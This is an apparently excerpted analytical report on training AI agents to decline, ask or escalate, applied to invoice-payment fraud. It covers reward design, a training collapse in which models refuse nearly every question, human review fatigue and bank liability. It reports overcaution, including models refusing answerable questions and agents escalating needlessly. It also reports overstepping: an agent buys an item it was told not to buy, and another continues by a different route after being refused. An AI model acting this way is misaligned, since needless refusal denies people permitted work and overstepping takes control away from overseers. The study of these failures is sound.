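*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the training signal without measuring the model's ability beforehand. It builds on TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining is better when *p*, the chance of answering correctly, is below 50%. *TIAR* estimates *p* from the attempts in each group that gave an answer, and adds 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for abstaining. If one answer was right and three were wrong, *p* is 25% and it adds 0.5. The adjustment encourages abstaining when *p* is below 50% and discourages it above 50%, with the strongest effect on very hard and very easy questions. In a single training run, the method beat TruthRL's fixed scheme on only 17 of 31 sets of questions.

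### Saying what is missing

A refusal is more useful if it tells someone what to do next. A payments controller who reads only "I could not complete this task" has to repeat the agent's work to find the problem. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian estimated how often agents that stopped named the condition they could not meet. Without a safety policy, Claude Opus 4.6 named it 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 49%.

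Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to explain its refusals. On an unanswerable question, the reward was 0.3 for refusing to answer, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the response correctly identified the missing information. On an answerable question, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing. About 30% of the questions in the reinforcement learning stage were unanswerable.

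On new questions of the same types, the trained model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 9.4% before training, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2% and correctly explained the problem in 46.5%. The smaller model also answered more of the answerable questions correctly than it did before training, though it wrongly refused 20.4% of them, up slightly from 18.8%.

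The penalty for wrongly refusing was essential. Without it, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also refused 36.2% of answerable ones. Removing the 0.7 bonus lowered the share of correct explanations only from 55.1% to 50.2%. Skipping an earlier stage, in which the model imitated about 4,600 worked examples from a larger model, lowered it to 8.5%. The model seems to have learned how to explain a refusal mainly from those examples.

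These rewards would suit payments poorly. Suppose an agent can always pay the right account when an email is genuine, and can always explain the problem when it is forged. If *u* is the chance of forgery, paying earns 1 − *u* on average and refusing earns *u* − (1 − *u*), or 2*u* − 1. Refusing is better only when *u* is above two thirds, so the agent would learn to pay even in some cases where the email was more likely forged than genuine.

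A study at the e-commerce company Shopify suggests that training on explained refusals can also help in a working product. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small agents that answer merchants' questions and report to a larger coordinating agent. In 1,086 of the 13,853 training examples, an agent declined and gave a reason. When one merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the original agent searched for customer tags that didn't exist, and the assistant reported that there were no such customers. The retrained agent replied that it had no filters for age or gender.

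Telling the agents in their instructions when to decline raised their share of correct responses from 68.5% to 70.5%, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.9%. Experts who reviewed 2,000 real queries agreed with 93% of the fine-tuned agents' decisions to decline, but found that the agents had declined only 70% of the queries they should have. That may be good enough for questions about shop statistics, but in payments, the queries that agents wrongly accept could include a request to pay a forged invoice.

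### How a sensible reward can lead to refusing everything

These rewards set the wrong threshold for payments, so a developer might use the true costs instead. Under Chow's rule, an agent that gets 1 for a right answer, −*λ* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). But in August 2026, Che and colleagues proved that a model trained on these rewards can end up abstaining every time.

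Suppose *λ* is 9, so the threshold is 90%. The training questions are half easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half hard, with a 30% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.3 − 9 × 0.7 = −6. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 0.25 per question overall. Training can instead go as follows:

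1. The model starts by answering nearly everything, which earns about −2.75 per question.
2. Training lowers its probability of answering, because the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones.
3. The same parameters influence the decision on every question, so the model also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones.
4. As the model answers less, its average reward rises from −2.75 towards zero. A developer watching this number would see steady improvement.
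5. The model ends up refusing almost everything, and hardly any training signal remains to correct it.

Developers usually try to prevent such drift by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show why this fails here. Let *a* be the probability of answering, and let *v* be the number inside the model that controls it, with *a* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*v*)). If *p* is the chance of being right, the two forces on *v* are

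*from the reward: a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ]*

*from the penalty: −a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀)*

where *v₀* is the original value of *v* and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Both forces contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The reward that should teach the model to answer easy questions and the pull back towards its original behaviour therefore disappear together.

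The pull grows as *v* moves away from *v₀*, but too little to offset the reward term. If *a* falls from 90% to 0.1%, *v* falls by about 9. With a typical *β* of 0.01, the term *β*(*v* − *v₀*) is then about −0.09, while the reward term averages −2.75. Measuring the distance from the original model in the opposite direction, which standard training does not do, would prevent a total collapse because that penalty grows without limit as the model stops answering.

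In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse happens only when three conditions hold. First, answering everything must score worse than refusing everything on the training questions as a whole. Second, the questions must share a limited set of internal signals that determine whether the model answers. Third, abstaining must be something the model chooses during training. If each question had its own control, for example, the model would settle close to Chow's rule.

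GRPO adds another problem when the model rarely answers, because a group of attempts then usually contains at most one answer. After GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, a single wrong answer discourages answering exactly as much as a single right one encourages it, whatever the value of *λ*. The effective threshold therefore falls to 50%. At this stage, a developer who set a penalty of 1,599 to match the risk of a £40,000 payment would be training the agent as if the penalty were 1.

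The researchers tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal. They tracked 500 questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. The same thing happened in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 100%, which shows that the hard questions caused the drop.

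In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. The model then began answering again, but its average probability of answering across the 500 questions recovered only to 65%. According to the theory, such a recovery is possible but can take a very long time.

This result gives limited reason for alarm about training in general, because all the models were from one family, the researchers built the training sets to meet the first condition, and they did not test refusals written in free text. Other researchers have trained models with a penalty of 1 and reduced errors without a collapse, perhaps because their questions were easier on average. Zhang, Fan and colleagues' 99.9% refusal rate resembles the collapse, but their refusal reward of 0.05 sets a threshold of only 5%, so their training met the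 first condition only if the untrained agent was right less than 5% of the time.

An accounts agent could easily meet that condition. If 1% of emailed changes of bank details are forged and *λ* is 1,599, paying without a check earns 0.99 − 15.99, or −15, on average. If 1 in 2,000 invoices in general is forged, it earns 0.2, so the condition fails. An agent trained mainly on suspicious cases might learn to refuse all changes of bank details. That would do little harm if each refusal led to a phone call, but the danger is that the agent might also stop paying routine invoices, because it uses the same parameters for both.

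### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues' solution is to take the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its score is

*α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²*

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the model gains by reporting its confidence accurately. The developer applies Chow's threshold only when the model is in use. Because the model always answers and always reports a confidence, there is no factor like *a*(1 − *a*) that can shrink the whole training signal to nothing.

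The weight *α* on being right has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, which rewards being right, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average. If its accuracy fell to 10% and it reported 10% confidence, its score would rise to 0.91. With *α* = 2, the two scores become 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. After training, the larger model answered 98% of questions at its threshold, and its accuracy was 94%. Che and colleagues used a simple probe to read the confidence from the model's internal activations, and did not test whether a model could learn to state it accurately in words.

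*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) supports keeping the decision to abstain outside the model. To find out what models gain from training to abstain, the researchers compared TruthRL, the method that Pan and colleagues adjusted, with a model not trained to abstain, whose least confident answers they withheld. For a fair comparison, they set the confidence threshold so that both models answered the same share of questions.

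TruthRL made fewer errors because it gave more right answers, which any training for accuracy might achieve. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the untrained model would have got wrong, compared with about 85% when a good confidence score was used to decide which answers to withhold.

The researchers therefore trained models only to be accurate and added a confidence threshold afterwards. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the best version had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length. On the other two models, the best version's average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The clearer benefit was that changing the threshold lets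 one model serve uses where mistakes are more or less serious, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often it answered.

The two approaches differ in when the confidence score is trained. Che and colleagues train the model to be accurate and to report its confidence at the same time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fit a probe after accuracy training, because accuracy training often makes the model's own confidence signals less reliable. With either approach, a company can change the threshold without retraining the model that answers.

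Neither study tested agents, and applying their question-answering methods to payments raises two problems. First, no amount of training will let a confidence score distinguish a genuine email from a perfect forgery with a different account number. Second, an agent may need to stop halfway through a task, ask a useful question and continue after the reply, rather than just withhold a final answer. It would not practise this if it had to finish every task in training. A reasonable compromise would be to train the agent to ask, as Trinh and colleagues did, and put the rule about when a payment needs a phone call in the harness.

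### What the training data contain

A model can only learn to notice the kinds of problems included in its training, or similar ones. The studies above used the following material.

| Study | When the model should ask or decline |
|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | A detail is missing, ambiguous or contradictory |
| Zhang, Fan and colleagues | The search agent is unlikely to find the answer |
| Liang and colleagues | A condition is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows the answer |
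| Xie, Lu and colleagues | The request is unclear or incomplete, or the agent cannot carry it out |
| Pan and colleagues; Che and colleagues; Zhang, Wang and colleagues | The model is unlikely to know the answer |

None of these categories covers an input that is complete and plausible but possibly forged. The forged email supplies every field the transfer tool needs, and the agent can make the transfer.

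Some of what these models learned should still help the accounts agent, which faces a contradiction between the register and the email. About a fifth of the blockers in HiL-Bench are contradictions, and a model that has learned to ask specific questions about conflicting instructions might ask which account number is right. It would also have learned that asking can count as doing the job well, which matters because earlier tests found that skill at a task does not make an agent good at holding back.

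But in HiL-Bench, a colleague always knows how to resolve the contradiction. The manager who assigned the invoice may have read only the same email as the agent. The manager would reply confidently, and a model trained on HiL-Bench would treat the blocker as resolved and pay the thief. With a new supplier, the agent may see no contradiction to ask about. Training on missing details could even make the agent less likely to ask, if it learns that a request is safe once every field has a value.

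Skills also transfer less well to different tasks than results on similar questions suggest. After training, Liang and colleagues' model declined 59 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions in their own test, but the gains on two sets of questions from other researchers were only 10 and 9 points. On one of those sets, the original model already declined 82%, so it had less room to improve. Going from any of these questions to forged invoices is a much bigger change.

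A developer could build training tasks about where inputs come from, but rewarding only the final outcome would teach the agent little. When an email is genuine, an agent that pays immediately and one that phones the supplier first both pay the right account and get the same reward. If 1% of emailed changes are forged, 99 out of 100 training tasks would give the agent no reason to check. Adding many more forgeries would give it more reason to check, but would also teach it that most of these emails are fraudulent and could create the conditions for a collapse.

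Rewarding the check itself would be better. The developer could give the agent the same email in several versions of a task. In one, the records include a phone call that confirmed the new account. In another, the agent can request such a call, and in a third it has no way to reach the supplier. The agent would earn full marks for paying in the first version, requesting the call in the second and escalating in the third, whether or not the email was genuine. The training would also need many routine invoices on which an unnecessary call loses points, or the agent would learn to request a call every time.

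## Payments: what can be checked and what it costs to stop too often

An accounts agent that asked someone to confirm every invoice by phone would rarely make a fraudulent payment, but it would save the department very little work. How often it should ask depends on what else can catch a fraudulent payment and how carefully people handle its requests.

The fraud is large enough to justify some checking. According to UK Finance, invoice and mandate scams cost British victims £41.3 million in 2025, about two thirds of it from business accounts. Annual business losses have fallen by more than a third since 2020, when they were £43.6 million. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, though this category also includes other frauds that use hijacked or imitated business email. CyberScoop reported that most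 of the money was sent by wire transfer.

### Checks before the money moves

British banks run a name check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that the service covers more than 99% of Faster Payments and runs over two million checks a day. If the accounts agent enters the supplier's name and the new account belongs to somebody else, the bank warns the agent before the money leaves.

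This works only if the agent takes the name from the supplier register. If the forged email says that a collections company now handles the supplier's invoices, and the agent enters that company's name, the bank may well report a match, because the thief chose both the name and the account. A thief can also explain a mismatch in advance, for instance by writing that the account is in the name of a parent company, or may manage to open an account in the supplier's own name. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn that criminals use deepfakes and synthetic identities to pass the checks banks make when opening an account.

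The measured effect on fraud is modest and uncertain. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compared fraud sent from the six largest banking groups to banks that had the name check with fraud sent to banks that did not. It included only the kinds of fraud that a name check might stop, such as impersonation and invoice scams.

| Change from the third quarter of 2020 to | Value of fraud | Number of frauds |
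|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The regulator also saw some evidence that fraudsters had moved to banks without the check. This widens the gap between the two groups even if total fraud stays the same, so the early figures may overstate the benefit. But the check now covers almost every bank, so fraudsters have fewer unprotected banks to move to. Several banks told the regulator that fraudsters had adapted by manipulating customers instead.

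The check seems to work better against honest mistakes. The value of accidentally misdirected payments fell by 35% in the first full year. This is expected, because a mistyped account number usually belongs to a stranger who has done nothing to make the name match.

A phone call to the number on file is still the better check against a thief. The Payment Systems Regulator similarly advises people to hang up on anyone who claims to be their bank and asks for money, and to call back using the bank's public contact details. How well the call works depends on what the caller asks. A busy clerk at the supplier might say yes to "Have you changed banks?" because of an unrelated change last year. It is safer for the caller to ask for the current account number and compare it with the one in the email.

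Companies also divide payment duties among people so that nobody can both add a supplier and send it money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments can undermine this control. A second approval restores it only if the approver makes the phone call, or at least sees a record of it that the agent could not have written.

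The company can also hold the first payment to a new account, which its bank will not necessarily do for it. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains that since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay certain payments by up to a further 72 hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, limits the delay to what is necessary and to four business days at most.

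The company could put its own one-day hold on payments to new accounts, but this helps only if somebody uses the day to call the supplier. The real supplier has no reason to complain until its payment is overdue, so without that call the thief still gets the £40,000, one day later.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Mandates are digitally signed documents, so any later alteration can be detected. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes three kinds. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants, a Cart Mandate gives the details of the purchase, and a Payment Mandate authorises the transfer. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a version with Checkout and Payment Mandates, signed with either the user's own credential or a key held by a trusted agent provider. Together with receipts, the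 mandates form a trail of evidence about the transaction.

AP2 is built around shopping, but the accounts department could use the same idea. Once the manager had signed a mandate to pay £40,000 into the account on file, nobody could change the account number without invalidating the signature. But if the agent copied the thief's account number from the email into the mandate before the manager signed it, the signature would protect that number. *Whispers of Wealth* makes the general point that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what is executed but does not constrain how the agent arrives at it.

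The order of the steps therefore matters. If the payments controller first phones the supplier and then signs a mandate naming the confirmed account, the harness can refuse any transfer that does not match the mandate.

Mandates also help settle some disputes. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. Luitel argues that the provider should turn each request into signed limits that the user approves, and that other companies' systems should check those limits before every action.

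### What a needless stop costs

The obvious cost of holding a genuine invoice is interest for late payment. The British government plans to make interest of 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate mandatory and to fine persistent late payers, according to Travers Smith's *Late payment*. If the base rate is 4%, an overdue invoice for £40,000 accrues £13.15 a day. Holding it until the next morning therefore costs less in interest than the £25 phone call.

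A lost discount can cost far more than a phone call. Suppose the supplier takes 2% off for payment within ten days. If the agent raises its doubt on the tenth day and the controller answers on the eleventh, the company loses £800, the cost of 32 phone calls. If the agent had raised the same doubt on the day the email arrived, the company would have paid only for the call. Training an agent to look at bank details when an invoice comes in, well before it is due, could therefore make stopping much cheaper without making the agent less cautious.

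Suppliers bear some of the cost too. Travers Smith cites research estimating that delayed payments in the UK cost £11 billion a year. Much of that presumably comes from customers who hold on to their money, and fraud checks account for only a small part. But a small supplier that needs the £40,000 for wages is in the same difficulty whatever the reason for the delay.

Some stops also end genuine transactions. Companies that supply name checks told the Payment Systems Regulator that some new customers of building societies and pension funds had opened accounts but not paid into them, after their banks warned that the receiving institution did not yet support name checks. The warning was not evidence of fraud. An agent that treats "could not check" as "probably forged" would make the same mistake with suppliers whose banks don't respond to name checks.

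The wider harm from stricter controls seems limited so far. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the same regulator commissioned, found that banks' stronger controls had made some payments harder, mainly those that banks considered risky, but use of Faster Payments kept growing. One provider's data suggested that extra approval screens may put some customers off, though its overall completion rate was stable. A company still has to count its own false stops, because these findings don't measure them.

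### An illustrative month

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments in a month, averaging £4,000, and five of them are forged. Reviewing payments can save at most 5 × £4,000, or £20,000. Each review costs £25.

| Share of genuine payments escalated | Genuine payments reviewed | Cost of those reviews | Most the reviews can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 200 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| 8% | about 800 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
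| 30% | about 3,000 | £75,000 | £20,000 |

Escalating 2% of genuine payments looks worthwhile. At 8%, the reviews cost as much as the fraud could. At 30%, the company would spend £75,000 to protect £20,000, so it would lose less by accepting the fraud. If £25 pays for half an hour of a reviewer's time, the 200 reviews at 2% take 100 hours, which one person can manage in a month, while the 3,000 at 30% take 1,500 hours and need about ten people.

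These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers catch every forged payment they see and stay equally accurate however many requests they get.

At 2%, escalation is still worth the money even with a fairly poor reviewer. If the agent escalates all five forged payments along with 200 genuine ones, the 205 reviews cost £5,125. They pay for themselves if the reviewer catches just over a quarter of the forgeries (5,125/20,000), and most managers would expect a person to do better than that.

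### How carefully people review requests

People did much worse in the largest recent experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and only 13.6% rejected the command.

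A reviewer with that catch rate would save the accounts department £2,720 at a cost of £5,125. A payments controller would probably do better. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, and they were reading code between other steps of a task. A controller has half an hour, a telephone and responsibility for the money. Anthropic was also using the study to support a product decision. Still, the testers missed so many bad commands that a company should measure its own reviewers before relying on them. It could use the same method, occasionally slipping a harmless forged request into the queue and counting how many get through.

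The study also bears on the assumption of constant accuracy. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Part of this drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. But it also fits alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them.

Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Only six testers rejected a command that auto mode had allowed, so adding human review after it would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

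Habit seems to develop over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents on public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on written comments.

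Yu and colleagues compared how often reviewers approved changes written by agents and by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the people's. By June, the approval rate for agents' changes was about ten percentage points higher than the rate for people's. This is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal with less scrutiny than it deserves. But reviewers may also have been responding to better code, which Yu and colleagues cannot rule out because they had no direct measure of its quality.

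An experiment with everyday tasks suggests that asking people to review less often doesn't necessarily make them review well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

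The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead, compared with about 40% in the group that decided every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and most of the unwanted actions that went ahead (133 of 148) did so because participants approved them when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show which feature caused the difference between the groups.

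### When people stop reading

Data from real use point the same way. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. We can't tell from this figure how many they read, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently do engage with some requests. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, which may explain much of the gap. Users may also read plans more carefully because plans come less often and describe what the agent intends to do.

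*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on in another way, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. If a controller refuses a transfer because of the account number, the refusal should therefore put the whole invoice on hold, so that the agent cannot send the same money another way.

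Some users respond to too many permission requests by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 problem reports, of which 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. One request showed only the name of a script, and approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

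A payment request can be just as uninformative. "Pay invoice 1187, £40,000, to the account ending 4471?" gives the controller no reason to hesitate. The request should also show that the account is new and that nobody has phoned the supplier.

### More escalations, fewer forgeries caught

An agent that escalates more payments will usually pass on more of the forged ones. But if the extra requests make reviewers less accurate, the company can end up catching fewer. Let *r* be the share of forged payments that the agent escalates and *k* the share of those that the reviewer catches. Then

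*share of forgeries caught = r × k*

Suppose the cautious agent in the monthly example escalates 2% of genuine payments and four of the five forged ones, and its reviewer catches 80% of the escalated forgeries. An agent that stops too often escalates 30% of genuine payments and all five forgeries, but its reviewer has become tired and catches 40% of the forgeries.

| | Cautious agent | Anxious agent |
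|---|---|---|
| Forged payments escalated | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Share of those the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Forged payments caught, on average | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Loss prevented | £12,800 | £8,000 |
| Cost of all reviews | £5,100 | £75,100 |

The anxious agent costs almost 15 times as much to supervise and protects less money. This can happen even if the reviewers' accuracy falls by less than half. Going from four forgeries to five raises *r* by a quarter, so the company catches fewer forgeries overall if *k* falls by more than a fifth. In Anthropic's study, the rate fell by about 70% between early requests and late ones.

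The 80% and 40% are invented, and no experiment has measured the corresponding figures for payments controllers. But two features of the example make some decline likely. Forgeries become rarer among the requests, from about 1 in 51 to 1 in 601, so the reviewer gets used to approving. The reviewer also has less time for each request. A single reviewer with 150 hours a month could spend the full half hour on each of 204 requests, but only three minutes on each of 3,004. Nobody can look up a supplier, phone it and speak to the right person in three minutes, so the reviewer would be approving payments from the agent's summary alone.

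Developers therefore cannot treat escalation as the safe choice whenever an agent is unsure, because each needless request leaves reviewers with less attention for a forged payment that arrives later.

### Stop every time, or pay and insure

An agent has two common-sense defaults when nobody has confirmed a payee. One is to stop every time. The other is to pay small amounts without a check and accept the occasional loss, covering it with insurance or money set aside.

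Arithmetic supports the second position. Suppose that 500 of the month's payments go to new or changed accounts and that all five forgeries are among them. Of these, 400 are for £500 and 100 are for £18,000, which keeps the average at £4,000. One in a hundred is forged in each group, so four small payments and one large one are forged. Assume that a phone call always catches a forgery.

| Policy for unconfirmed payees | Calls | Fraud losses | Total |
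|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without calling | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Call about every payment | £12,500 | £0 | £12,500 |
| Call only about the £18,000 payments | £2,500 | £2,000 | £4,500 |

Calling only about the large payments is by far the cheapest policy, because a 1% chance of losing £500 costs £5 on average, much less than a call.

Thieves may respond to a limit by sending smaller invoices, but in the example, small forgeries would have to rise from four to more than 20 a month before calling about all 400 would save money. A company can also cap the total that an unconfirmed account may receive, though a thief with many accounts could get round it.

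A stronger argument for stopping is that a false account number saved in the supplier register can divert later, larger payments. Small losses are therefore tolerable only if paying an unchecked account never marks it as confirmed. Fraud also does harm that doesn't appear in the company's books. UK Finance points out that money stolen from victims still goes to organised crime even when they are reimbursed, and the same is true of losses that a company has insured.

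Insurance is of limited help. An insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out, so a company that loses a steady £2,000 a month would do better to cover that itself. Insurance makes more sense for a rare loss of £18,000 or £40,000, but an insurer has good reason to demand a phone call before payments of that size, and the company would then still have to check them.

For most accounts departments, the mixed policy looks best, with a low limit on what any unconfirmed account can receive and a confirmation call for anything above it. Always stopping is better for a company that handles few changes of bank details, because the calls take little time and the rule is simpler for the harness to enforce.

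### Who bears the loss

If the agent sends the £40,000 to a thief, the company will normally still owe the supplier. Whether a bank reimburses the company depends mainly on the company's size. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse eligible victims who were tricked into authorising a payment, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The rule covers individuals, charities and micro-businesses, and applies to payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts. Victims have 13 months to claim.

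A company with its own accounts department and payments controller is probably too large to qualify. It can ask its bank to try to recover the money, but it loses whatever the bank does not get back. In 2025, business victims of invoice scams got back 38% of their losses, while people with personal accounts got back 71%.

Liability seems to change what banks do. Frontier Economics found that the value of fraud sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of the new rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It estimated the banks' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year. Receiving banks had a new incentive to look for thieves' accounts, because they now paid half of each eligible loss.

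The fall may have other causes. The rule applied to every bank at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group. It relied partly on the fact that the banks with the highest fraud rates improved the most, which is evidence of an effect, though unusually high rates also tend to fall by themselves. Some fraud probably moved to payments outside the rule. (UK Finance reports a 19% rise in this kind of fraud in 2025. Its count includes payments outside the rule and goes by the date on which banks closed each case, so it includes many older scams.)

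The sending bank has good reason to delay a doubtful payment from an eligible customer. If it lets a forged £40,000 payment through, it may owe £20,000. If it delays a genuine one, it has to cover the resulting interest and late charges but not wider losses such as a missed investment, as TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation* explains. When the customer is a larger company, the bank faces the same charges for a needless delay but usually has no duty to refund a theft. It therefore has a financial incentive to let the payment through, so the company has to rely more on its own checks.

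An eligible business may be tempted to check too little, because it gains little by paying for phone calls to verify payments if the bank will refund a stolen one. The rule limits this temptation by letting banks deduct an excess of up to £100 and by requiring customers to meet a standard of caution, which includes paying attention to the bank's warnings. Banks have rejected only about 3% of eligible claims for failing to meet that standard.

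It is less clear how these rules apply when the agent was deceived. Frontier Economics defines the fraud as one in which a *consumer* is "manipulated, deceived or persuaded" into authorising a payment. If only the agent read the forged email, a bank could argue that nobody was deceived. It could also argue that if the agent ignored a name warning, the business failed to meet the standard of caution. The business would reply that it had delegated the payment, so deceiving its agent counted as deceiving the business.

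American law is also unsettled. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Can You Get Your Money Back* that legal protections are murky for people whose agents make a financial mistake. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. Luitel notes in the Fortune article that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the final payment across different companies' systems.

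The British split between banks assigns no share of the loss to the agent's developer. Unless its contract with the company provides otherwise, the developer may lose a customer after a theft but not the £40,000, while it could lose many customers if its agent became known for stopping needlessly. It therefore has a reason to favour agents that finish the job. The company could change this by making the developer pay for any transfer to an unconfirmed account. But the developer could then protect itself by having the agent escalate everything, so the contract would also have to charge it for needless reviews.
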